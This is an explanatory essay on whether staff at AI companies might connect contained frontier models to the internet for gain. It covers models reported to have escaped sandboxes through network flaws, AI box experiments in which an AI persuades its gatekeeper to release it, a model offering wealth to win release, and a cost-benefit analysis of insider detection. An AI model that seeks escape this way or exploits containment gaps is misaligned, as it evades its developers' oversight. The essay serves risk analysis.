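# Insider temptation at AI companies: staff who might connect a contained model to the internet for personal gain

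## What does it mean to connect a contained model for personal gain?

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their AI models but restrict some of them. A model in training may have no internet connection. A company may give a few testers full access to a model that can plan working cyberattacks, while the public gets a version that refuses such requests. Some of the people who maintain these limits can also loosen them, such as the engineers who configure the networks, the researchers who build the tests, and the contractors who run evaluations. Insider temptation is the possibility that one of these people will connect a restricted model to the outside world for money.

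As of November 2026, there is no public record of an AI company's employee connecting a contained model to the internet for profit. The evidence has to come from incidents in which models reached the internet through somebody's mistake or the models' own actions, from cases of insiders abusing other kinds of systems, and from arguments that go back to 2001.

### The terms

*Insider Threat Mitigation*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an *insider* broadly as anyone who has or once had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources, including custodians and repair technicians. For AI companies, a narrower definition is enough, covering employees, contractors and suppliers with authorised access to the company's systems. A researcher at Apollo Research, an outside firm that tests whether AI models work covertly against their developers,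 would count as an insider at OpenAI once she had access to its unreleased models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed to such access in November 2026, and assessors can also receive source code, training data and monitoring systems where an evaluation needs them.

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, reduce insider risk to authorised access and an action that can do damage, whether or not the insider intends it. They argue that AI models on government networks meet both conditions and that security programmes should treat the models as insiders. That may well be sensible for a security office, but for the question of personal gain, "insider" has to mean a person, because a model earns no salary and owns no shares.

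*Containment* means the technical and organisational limits on what a model can reach and who can use it. Older writing calls this "boxing" or "confinement". One example is the "offline world" that OpenAI built for training, a store of indexed and cached web pages that its models browse instead of the live internet (Engadget, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) sort containment methods by how much they hinder the work. Light containment includes firewalls, virtual machines and software sandboxes (sealed-off areas where a program can run without touching anything else). Heavy containment might mean letting the AI answer only a few yes/no questions, or putting its data centre somewhere very inaccessible. Babcock et al. expected researchers to refuse heavy containment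 because it would slow them down too much.

An *unsafeguarded model* is a version that runs without the refusals or filters of the public one. The OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 ran without the usual guardrails because OpenAI had intended them to stay in a sandbox, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI was relying on the sandbox in place of those guardrails, so anyone who gives such a model a way out removes most of the remaining protection.

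*Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it. For example, someone could copy a checkpoint, which is a set of weights that a company saves partway through training, to a rented computing cluster and run the model there.

*Egress* is traffic leaving a protected network. After the July break-in, OpenAI reduced the connections through which a model might reach the internet but still allowed egress for metrics, logging and authentication services. Containment tends to fail at these connections. Business Standard reports that OpenAI set AI agents to attack its own training environments, and the agents found flaws in almost every one of these services, which gave them limited internet access.

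An *air gap* is the physical separation of a computer or network from the internet. Offline training does not necessarily involve one. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI isolates its training environment with restricted sandboxes, virtual machines, and network and cloud boundaries. A full air gap would be expensive. *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom, relays former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler's remark to Fortune that separating AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving the research teams inside them, in Iowa or elsewhere. The difference matters for insiders because defeating an air gap takes somebody in the building with a cable or a drive, whereas a person with the right permissions can change a network boundary from a desk.

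### Four events that look alike

News reports about models "getting loose" run together several things that have different causes and different remedies.

| Event | Who acts | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing the weights | A person | A copy of the model now sits on machines that the company does not control | An engineer copies a checkpoint to a private server |
| Connecting a contained model | A person | The model stays on the company's machines but gains a route outside that the company has not approved | An engineer adds a firewall exception so that a model under test can reach a trading account |
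| Using an approved model for private ends | A person | Nothing about the model's reach; only the purpose is improper | An employee does paid freelance work with the company's internal coding assistant |
| A model getting out by itself | The model | The model finds or makes a route that no person meant to give it | A model in training exploits a network misconfiguration |

Insider temptation here means the event in the table's second row when someone does it knowingly and for gain. Its economics differ from those of theft. A thief has to move a very large file past the company's defences and then pay for computers that can run it. Someone who connects a model uses the company's own computers, which avoids that expense, but the company can cut the connection whenever it notices. An outsider can also copy a model's abilities without its weights or inside access, by training a second model on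 the first one's answers. This is called *distillation*, and OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that the copy can pick up the skills without the safeguards.

Connecting a model is harder to distinguish from using it privately. Suppose a researcher who is allowed to question a contained model at a terminal asks it which shares to buy, then places the orders that evening from her own phone. No packet of data has crossed the boundary in an unapproved way. Doing this once looks like misuse of a model she was allowed to talk to. But if she types in market prices every day and acts on every reply, it seems fair to say that she has connected the model, because she is relaying information in both directions as a slow network connection would.

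In several incidents in 2026, models got out by themselves. On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and gained limited internet access. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The same month, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which its model Claude gained access to the open internet, according to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*. Neither company has attributed these events to an employee who stood to profit.

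People sometimes give contained models internet access without seeking personal gain. Irregular, a firm that runs security evaluations of AI models, gave models internet access during tests because it had not configured the isolation controls for them. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that the firm corrected the error the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Impatience is another possible cause. Babcock and colleagues worried that a researcher would break something security-critical to get around an annoying limitation. An accident, a shortcut and a bribe could all leave the same wrong setting in a configuration file, so it is hard to infer motive from a list of incidents unless somebody investigates.

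Official guidance on insider threats has started to cover AI, though it mostly addresses harms other than connecting a contained model to the internet. CISA updated its guide in September 2026, and according to Security Today's *CISA expands insider threat guidance* (2026), it warns of insiders who poison training data, alter a model's parameters, or expose sensitive information through unapproved AI systems. The first two damage the model and the third leaks the organisation's data, whereas an insider who connects a contained model gives a working model a way out.

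### Where the idea came from

Carl Feynman described the money motive on 15 June 2001, in a message to SL4, a mailing list whose members argued about superhuman AI. Another member had imagined visiting a confined AI for thirty minutes, without a key to the box and with a gun ready to shoot its processor. Feynman answered with a story in which the AI never tricks or threatens anybody. Five visitors go in, one after another. The first comes out with stock tips that make him a billionaire. The others bring back advice that mends a marriage, a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the insights for a spiritual movement, and the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia. The AI never asks for its freedom, but the visitors ask for it, and the billionaire offers the keepers five billion dollars to let the AI run a mutual fund.

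Feynman went on to ask who would hold out, mentioning the board of directors, the crowd on the lawn, the government, and the system administrator who has walked off with a backup tape. His message therefore already includes a bribe to connect the model, a theft of the model, and pressure on the whole company. He thought "spooky mental control" of humans was possible, but pointed out that his story didn't need it and was stronger without it. It is still a story, and it depends on an AI whose tips reliably make people rich. But it gets the structure of the problem right, because the person with access wants something the model can supply and the restriction stands in the way. The man with the money and the keeper of the box are different people in Feynman's version, though at an AI company they could be the same person.

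The better-known AI box experiment ruled out paying the gatekeeper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, played the AI in a private chat with another person, the gatekeeper, who bet $20 that he could not persuade them to let him out. Yudkowsky staked nothing, and won. He recounts the game in a footnote to *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, and adds that he did not cheat by offering the other player $21 to concede. The experiment is some evidence, informal and from a very small sample, that a person can persuade a gatekeeper through conversation, but it did not test what a gatekeeper would do for pay.

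Academic work on AI containment discussed human weakness before it discussed personal gain. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published *Thinking inside the box*, a paper on "oracle" AIs that only answer questions, and called the human component of such a system exceptionally vulnerable. Five years later Babcock and colleagues identified a risk that a disloyal employee would deliberately release an advanced AI "for ideological reasons". They also wrote that a sufficiently capable AI might "make compelling offers or threats" to the people around it, but they did not connect the two ideas, which together come close to describing a paid insider.

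They did offer one reassurance, that only a very small number of people would need to deal with the AI directly, so a laboratory could screen and train them with care. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, whose role the company had confirmed, gave a different account on the social network X in September 2026. According to InfoCom, thousands of researchers build, modify and test the environments in which the models train. Presumably not all of them can open a route to the internet, but this is far from a small, carefully selected group.

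### Is anything still in a box?

Yudkowsky and Soares now think events have overtaken the debate about containing AI. On If Anyone Builds It, they argue that an AI under a dozen metres of concrete is safe but useless, and that companies build AI because they want it to have large effects. A model that can read email and browse the web earns more than one that cannot, so companies connect their models on purpose and as fast as they can. They write that the idea of companies keeping an advanced AI in a box "seems rather quaint". If that is the full picture, an insider has nothing to sell, because the employer has already connected the model to the internet.

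This is plainly right about products on sale, but it was partly right about models in development when the page was written, and it has become less so. The page makes an exception for training, when it says AIs get no internet access, although the computers they train on are online. Even this exception understated the access some models had. In August 2026 OpenAI said that right after the Hugging Face break-in it had paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, so some of its research models evidently had such tools. Since then the companies have moved towards containing their models. OpenAI restarted its frontier training on 1 October without live internet access. InfoCom reports that Anthropic had begun to limit its newest models' access two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy on 23 October.

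In late 2026 at least these things were still behind restrictions:

- Unreleased models. OpenAI keeps the live internet out of frontier training and regards it as unnecessary for most evaluation as well, according to Engadget. Some models stay unreleased for longer than planned: Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, covered the company's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.
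- Unsafeguarded versions. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* gives this as a reason for treating research differently from customer use: models in development may not yet have finished their safety and alignment training.
- Full cyber capabilities. Axios (September 2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reported that only a small group of testers would get everything that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, can do in this field.
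- Isolated tests, such as the security evaluations that Irregular runs, where a live connection is a fault in the set-up.

These are also, as it happens, the models for which somebody outside might pay most, since no customer can buy the same thing openly.

Yudkowsky and Soares's second argument is that an AI could act in the world even if it could talk to only one person, whom they call Alice. If Alice uses its answers to build technology that she could not have invented, she will have to take many steps she does not understand, and the AI can act through her. The argument is about AI far beyond human ability, and for such AI it seems strong, because no amount of extra isolation would help if the AI can influence the world through the answers people want from it.

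Babcock and colleagues would concede much of this. They too regarded containment only as a way to test and develop systems until better methods exist, not as a long-term solution. If a sandbox can still hold a model at least some of the time, it matters a great deal whether someone with the right permissions will open it.

The objection still largely holds once a model leaves research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November 2026, separates research, where the company relies on sandboxes, from internal deployment, where it relies on alignment tests and close monitoring. IT之家 reports that in internal deployment, OpenAI's staff can give a model access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. An employee who wants a model with broad access for a private scheme may then not need to open a new connection, and the offence becomes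 private use of an approved model. The restriction on research models is also provisional, since OpenAI plans to keep frontier training offline only until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget notes that the company has not described what those improvements would be.

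## How could a contained model make money for someone who connects it?

An employee of an AI company can pay to use a public model, so connecting a contained one is worth the risk to her only if it offers something public models don't. It may be more capable than any model on sale, or it may answer requests that the public version refuses. The company also pays for the computing, which matters for jobs that run for days.

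An insider could make money from a contained model in about five ways. The table lists what each would need and what trace it would leave. It is based on reasoning about how each would work, because there are no public cases of insiders using contained models this way to check it against.

| Route | Internet access | Safeguards removed | Answers copied out by hand | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading or betting on the model's forecasts | Only for frequent trades | Rarely | Enough for occasional bets | Questions in the company's logs; an account with a broker or betting site |
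| Running a side business on it | Only if customers' requests go straight to the model | Rarely | Enough for reports or short pieces of code | Heavy use that matches no work project; invoices and payments |
| Finding software flaws | Not for studying public code; yes if the model itself attacks a live system | Usually | Often enough, since a finding can be short | Long technical sessions in the logs; stolen money or a payment from a buyer |
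| Selling access to outsiders | Yes, in practice | Often, since a buyer can get the safeguarded version openly | Too slow for most buyers | Steady traffic to an unfamiliar destination; regular payments |
| Taking a bribe to connect it | Yes, this is what the buyer pays for | If the buyer wants it | No | A changed setting under somebody's name; messages with the buyer; a payment |

The first three routes can work without connecting the model to the internet. An employee can memorize a stock tip, and perhaps the gist of a software flaw. Cutting the model off from the internet therefore does little to stop an employee who has permission to talk to it and wants only a few answers.

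### Trading and betting

The largest reported gain from AI forecasts came from a prediction market, a site where people bet on future events. According to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Theo Summer, a founder of the forecasting company Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on the American site Kalshi. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* ranks this as the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is an extreme case. It shows that someone can make a fortune this way, but not how likely that is, because nobody has counted the people who tried something similar and lost. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, has made a more ordinary gain on the same site, 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio.

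Founders also describe profits in the stock market. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) describes meeting one who claimed to be beating the market by 25% with a portfolio built so that general rises and falls cancel out. Alexander considered whether this was luck but on the whole believed him. These figures still come from the founders themselves.

Researchers who track a whole group of AI traders, including the ones that lose, find much worse results. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier models $10,000 each in real money and let them trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. On Polymarket, a rival site, the same models lost 1.1% on average over a shorter period. An employee who had secretly connected one of them to a Kalshi account with $10,000 in it would have risked her job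 and lost at least $1,600. But the models are now several generations old, and two months is a short trial.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers a longer record, from two fleets of cryptocurrency agents built by one laboratory. Users funded 3,505 agents in the first fleet with real money, while most agents in the second traded with simulated money. Neither fleet showed any edge in predicting whether prices would rise or fall. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated account that gained 34.5% between March and August, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. The account ran on fixed fallback rules, so its return is poor evidence of a language model's skill.

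*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) is the most careful test of stock-picking. Wang had six models trade shares in 56 large American companies through three past periods (a rally, a slow decline and a crash), showing them each headline only after the minute it was published. Wang then separated the return from choosing well, called alpha, from the return from simply holding the market or popular types of share. Alpha was not statistically significant in any of the 91 runs. The average decision ranked at the 54th percentile when compared with random picks from the same sector on the same day, while chance would give the 50th.

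Wang tested small and mid-sized models, but the case that matters most here is a model better than those on sale. Recent forecasting results give some reason to expect more from such a model. In September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament open to people and machines, for the first time. Two months earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* rated several systems as equal to *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of prediction, on the institute's own benchmark. The institute cautions that it last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since.

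A model that matches the best human forecasters may still not make money, because a bettor profits only by being right where the market price is wrong. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) compared 527 entrants on the same benchmark with the market prices the benchmark had given them, and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price. None reliably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. The two that came closest were an AI system from the company Cassi and the superforecasters, so a model as good as a superforecaster could easily make no profit after fees.

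A further problem for an insider is that the successful forecasters use much the same models as everybody else. Alexander describes a typical system as a frontier model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that leads it through a research process. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner of the Metaculus Cup, told Hindustan Times that building it took him under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. An employee with Liang's talent could do the same at home on a public model, if her employer's rules on outside work allowed it. Connecting a contained model would pay only if it forecast noticeably better than public ones, and there is no published estimate of how much better an unreleased model forecasts. An employee could also bet on her employer's secrets without using a model, as in the prediction-market cases at AI companies.

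She would also have trouble telling whether she had an edge. Pairs of Wang's runs that used the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so one good month would be weak evidence. If she tested the model on old prices instead, it might do well only because it had memorized them. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved in 2022, without giving it any data, and its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves. For dates after its training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which is statistically compatible with zero.

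### A side business

Forecasts can also be sold as a service. Human superforecasters can charge more than $10,000 for a forecast and take a week to produce it, according to Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch needs ten minutes and a few dollars. Hedge funds are the quickest to buy, according to Preseen's other founder, Veniamin Veselovsky, quoted in The Straits Times. An insider could pass off a contained model's forecasts as her own consulting, or sell code it writes as freelance work.

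An insider could profit from the difference between $10,000 and a few dollars, but anyone with a public model can undercut the human experts too, so competition will presumably bring the price down. Her advantages over those competitors are free computing and whatever the contained model does better. That seems a small advantage for most office work. It would be larger for jobs that need a lot of computing and for work that public models refuse, such as some work involving software flaws.

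### Software flaws

In 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme and the training programme MATS, found a way to measure AI hacking in dollars. They used *smart contracts*, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and move money automatically. The code is public, and a flaw in it can let a stranger take the funds, so a flaw is worth as much as the contract holds. The researchers collected 405 contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025 and let AI agents attack copies of them in a simulator.

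Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together took $4.6 million in simulated money from contracts that attackers had robbed only after the models' training data ended. This total doesn't show how much the models could earn in practice. Two contracts supplied 92% of it, and the researchers had pointed the agents at contracts they already knew to be vulnerable. They note that profit can't be calculated from such a test, because a real thief would also have to spend time and money on contracts that turn out to be sound.

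The sums have since grown. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) ran an updated version of the test on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected users. In simulation, the model took $35 million from 12 contracts that, as before, real attackers had already robbed. The next-best model took about $20 million. The gap of about $15 million is the closest thing to a published figure for what a restricted model adds over its nearest rival, but 12 contracts is a tiny sample, and most of the gap arose because only Mythos Preview broke all 12.

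A second experiment by Xiao and colleagues resembles what someone using a model for private gain would have to do. They had Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 search 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each agent found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation. GPT-5's search cost $3,476 at normal prices, leaving a profit of $218. An insider running the search on her employer's computers would avoid nearly all of that cost, but $3,694 is still a very small reward for committing a crime.

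She would also have competition. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000. A well-meaning hacker got to the money exposed by the other flaw before any thief did and returned it to its owners. Models have improved a lot since that search, so an agent today might find many more flaws, but rivals and defenders have better models too. In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to twelve months, which would make an insider's lead over the public short.

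Flaws in ordinary software may be worth more, since far more people use it. Cheng and colleagues also describe a benchmark built from 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Mythos Preview turned 21 of them into attacks that gave full control of the engine's process, and no other model succeeded with any of them under the same conditions. Developers had already fixed all 41 flaws, and the benchmark doesn't measure what price such an attack would fetch. But the results show a large difference in ability between a restricted model and the others at the time, which the trading studies do not.

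Finding a flaw and profiting from it can be separate steps. The smart-contract agents worked on local copies of the blockchain, so a model could find flaws while staying contained. The theft or the sale of the finding has to happen outside, but a person can do that later.

### Selling access and taking bribes

An employee could sell a customer access to the model, perhaps for months, or take a bribe, for which they may only have to change one setting and ignore what happens next. There is no public price for either at an AI company, so the nearest comparison is what criminals offer staff at other firms.

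Advertised prices vary with what the employee's access lets the buyer do:

- $1,000 to $7,000 to lift a ban on a social media account, and $1,000 a day for a FedEx worker who can upload tracking information. These come from research by the security firm TrendAI, which ITPro's *'The easiest way into a company isn't always through a vulnerability anymore'* summarises.
- Usually $3,000 to $15,000 for one-off access or a particular piece of information, and up to $10,000 for an insider at a cloud provider. Check Point Research published these findings in December 2025, according to @IT's *サイバー犯罪者は企業の従業員をいくらで「闇堕ち」させるのか？* (2026). It also found adverts seeking staff at Apple, Samsung and Xiaomi.
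- $10,000 to $15,000, also from Check Point, for a telecoms employee who will help move a victim's phone number to a new SIM card, so that the criminal receives the victim's login codes.

Help Net Security's *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (2026) describes a study by the security firm Intel 471 of 85 records from underground forums and messaging channels, of which 45 concerned recruitment and 17 mentioned technology firms. Criminal recruiters offered insiders a fee per action, a single payment for access or data, or a share of the revenue. Some proposed escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have delivered. A revenue share would suit the sale of a contained model, since neither side could know in advance how much the model would earn.

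These offers show what people say they will pay. An advert may get no answer, and some advertisers are presumably swindlers. Intel 471's sample also doesn't measure how common the practice is. Hospodářské noviny's *Pomstychtiví zaměstnanci vynášejí z firem citlivá data* reports that a hacker did pay an employee of the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike over half a million Czech crowns (more than $20,000) in connection with a leak of the firm's data.

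These sums are a poor guide to what a buyer would pay for a contained model. The buyer of a phone-number swap pays according to what he expects to steal from one victim. A buyer who believed that a model could take millions from smart contracts might offer an employee a hundred times as much, although his belief would rest on simulations. He might instead wait a few months for a similar model to go on sale.

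### Why a live connection is worth more than an answer

An employee might connect the model, rather than carry its answers out in her head, because much of an AI agent's work consists of repeated rounds in which it acts, sees what happened and adjusts. Nobody could relay all those rounds by hand alongside a job. The agents in Zhang and colleagues' trial made a decision every 15 to 45 minutes for 57 days. If they never paused, each model went through about 1,800 to 5,500 rounds, every one with fresh prices going in and orders coming out. In the first of the two cryptocurrency fleets, each agent called its model about 100 times a day.

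Speed matters as well as volume. Wang studied how share prices moved after news in 2026 and found no measurable move left to profit from an hour after a headline appeared. An employee who reads a headline to the model at her desk and places the order after work is too late. Wang's own agents traded only after every fifth market close and made about 43 decisions between January and November 2026, few enough for a person to copy out by hand. Those decisions were no better than chance.

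A live connection also means that the insider does not need to understand or even watch what the model does. In the smart-contract study, an agent had up to an hour to read a contract and write, test and repair an attack, and it could do this unattended. A simulator provided the feedback in that study, but for work with no good simulator, such as serving customers or trading in a real market, feedback has to come from outside.

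The routes that leave the least evidence are limited to what one person can read, remember and type. A connection removes that limit, but it produces network traffic for as long as it runs. It also lets the model carry out a bad strategy as fast as a good one, and the trading evidence so far suggests that bad strategies would have been more common.

### Could the model make the offer?

In all of these cases, including Feynman's story, the idea comes from a person and the AI only answers questions. A model could also propose the deal itself. It owns no money, so it would have to offer a forecast, a piece of work or a promise. These pass through containment easily because they look like any other answer. LessWrong Wiki's *AI boxing* lists offering "enormous wealth, power and intelligence" first among the practical ways a boxed AI could get itself released.

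The employee would have to believe the offer. Human criminals use escrow and staged payments because they do not trust each other, but nobody holds escrow for a language model. The model could do little more than give her something first. A few good share tips would be weak proof because they could be luck, but she could check a working software exploit within minutes. Even then, she would have no guarantee that the model would provide more once she had connected it.

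The AI box experiment tested whether a person playing an AI could persuade a gatekeeper to release it without real payment. Under Yudkowsky's 2002 rules, the AI player may promise "the moon and the stars on a diamond chain" within the story, but may not offer anything of value outside it, even through someone else. The gatekeeper must keep talking for at least two hours and has sole authority to open the box. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release phrase does not count. Yudkowsky wrote down most of these rules only after the first two games, but he says he followed the ban on payments in both.

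Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, and both let Yudkowsky out. He would have paid Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they had refused. The account on If Anyone Builds It has the $20 stake the other way round. Yudkowsky's later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could talk his way out. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped, because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose.

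So in all five games the gatekeeper was financially better off keeping the box shut. That makes the three releases more surprising, but we can learn little from them about what an employee would do for a reward. Yudkowsky dismissed the guess that he had won by having the AI offer a trillion dollars, because a gatekeeper would "just go on saying 'No'". He is probably right about a game in which everyone knows the money is imaginary, but his reasoning doesn't carry over to a tip that has already made somebody money.

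Other people have repeated the game. Justin Corwin ran 26 trials with no time limit, on people he had approached himself, and the LessWrong Wiki records that he too won many but not all. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage claims two wins, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a gatekeeper giving in under rules that still excluded real bribes. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". His protocol forbids either player to reveal anything beyond the outcome unless both agree, and he has not published his transcripts, so nobody can tell which arguments worked, or whether they would work on someone who took the job seriously.

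*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides far better evidence on persuasion in general. It reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, and 5.6 points further than the best performers in a persuasion tournament. It also moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of them world champions, even though the debaters had picked the topics and researched them for pay.

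The debaters then had about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, and still lost. They matched it only when the researchers forced it to write as briefly and slowly as a person. The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it delivers, about 37 checkable claims per conversation compared with 12 when it was slowed down. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and the people it talked to mostly couldn't tell which ones were.

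In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while professional fundraisers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years raised it by 6.6 pence. When participants made another decision about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. The AI's effect on political opinions also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

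This is strong evidence that an AI can persuade strangers to do small things, and it makes the role-play results easier to believe. But nobody offered the participants anything. They gave up at most a pound, broke no rule, and did not risk losing their jobs or going to prison. They had volunteered for online surveys and had no training in resisting persuasion, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that other people may respond differently. An engineer at an AI company knows that she is talking to a model and that she must not connect it, and she would need to stay willing for as long as the scheme lasted.

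Other differences make the engineer more vulnerable. She may talk to the same model every working day, whereas most of the participants had only one or a few conversations, and Hackenburg and colleagues regard the effect of repeated contact as an open question. A bribe also doesn't have to change her mind, since she can want the money and still think the restriction is sensible. Yudkowsky's page suggests that others try a version of the game closer to her position, in which the gatekeeper is physically able to free the AI but has no right to.

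## When would a well-paid researcher take the risk?

The $15,000 that criminals offer a telecoms worker would hardly tempt an AI researcher who stands to lose millions of dollars in pay and shares, but a cut of $35 million might. The gain she would need depends on what she would lose and how likely the company is to catch her.

### Crime as a bet

In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), the economist Becker treats crime as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if she expects more *utility* from it than from any other use of her time and resources, or roughly, if she expects it to leave her better off on average, by her own standards. On his account, some people become criminals because they have more to gain or less to lose than others, though their basic motives may be the same.

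In Becker's version a convicted offender keeps the income from the offence, Y, and pays a penalty worth f. If p is the chance of conviction, her expected utility is

EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

If she cares only about the average amount of money, the offence pays when Y is greater than pf.

An insider might well lose the proceeds too, since a court can order her to give them up. So suppose that she gains G if nobody finds out, and that if the company catches her she keeps nothing and loses L. She comes out ahead on average when

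(1 − p)G > pL

In other words, G must be greater than L multiplied by the odds of detection, p/(1 − p). Those odds are 1 to 9 when the chance of detection is 10%, 1 to 1 at 50%, and 9 to 1 at 90%. As detection becomes more likely, the gain she needs rises slowly at first and then very fast.

### One pay package

To keep the numbers realistic, this example uses the pay, but no other details, of a former OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in a meeting room. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that he earned $385,000 a year and received a $2.2 million share grant when he joined in July 2025.

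If an engineer on this package would lose the whole grant and three years' pay, L is about $3.36 million. If her shares have vested and the company can't take them back, L is only the three years' pay, about $1.16 million. The table gives the gain at which the bet breaks even, in millions of dollars. The last column uses Becker's original assumption that the engineer keeps the proceeds whatever happens.

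| Chance of detection | Shares at risk | Shares vested and safe | Shares at risk, but she keeps the proceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 3.36 | 1.16 | 1.68 |
| 90% | 30.2 | 10.4 | 3.02 |

All the inputs are illustrative. The grant may be worth much more or less by now, part of it may have vested, and three years of lost pay is a guess. L also leaves out prison, which Becker prices as lost earnings plus the value a person puts on her freedom, so a year in prison costs more to someone who would have earned $385,000 outside. But three years' pay is too much if the company lets her go quietly and she finds another job. If that job paid half her old salary, L would fall to about $2.78 million, even with the shares at risk.

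Vesting cuts the required gain by about two-thirds at every level of detection. Whether the researcher can keep the money if caught matters most when detection is likely. At a 10% chance of detection, keeping it makes almost no difference, but at 90% it reduces the required gain from $30.2 million to $3.02 million. When detection is likely, an insider who thinks she can hide cryptocurrency from the courts therefore needs a much smaller gain than one whose broker will freeze her account.

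For a gain G and a loss L, the bet is financially worth taking only if the researcher thinks the chance of detection is below G/(G + L). With her shares at risk, that threshold is about 0.45%, or one in 220, for a $15,000 bribe. It rises to 36% for a gain of $1.9 million, the size of the Kalshi winnings, and to 91% for $35 million, the amount that Claude Mythos Preview took from smart contracts in simulation.

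That last number overstates the temptation, because the formula treats G as certain if nobody catches her, and a simulated theft from contracts already known to be vulnerable is far from a certain gain. If a $35 million scheme has only a one in ten chance of working, its expected gain is $3.5 million and the threshold drops to 51%. The sums in Xiao and colleagues' search for new flaws were far smaller. For $3,694, she would take the risk only if the chance of detection were below about one in 900.

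The total chance of detection also grows with each day a connection stays live, whereas an employee who memorizes one answer runs the risk only once. If the chance of discovery is 1% each day, the total reaches 44% after 57 days, the length of the Kalshi trial in which six models all lost money.

The calculations so far assume that the engineer is indifferent to risk, which people with a comfortable income usually aren't. Suppose that her total wealth, including the grant and the pay she expects, is $5 million, and that losing half of it would be as bad for her as doubling it would be good. With the shares at risk and a 50% chance of detection, she would need about $10.2 million to take the risk, three times the figure in the table.

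### Pay that the employee can forfeit

If a larger loss deters people, an employer can deter them by giving them more to lose. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, applied this idea to officials who might take bribes. According to a page of student notes on the paper, *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (2016), they proposed two methods. An employer can pay higher wages and monitor performance, so that officials gain more by staying honest, or it can make enforcers "partners" of the victims in claiming compensation. The first method is easier to apply at an AI company.

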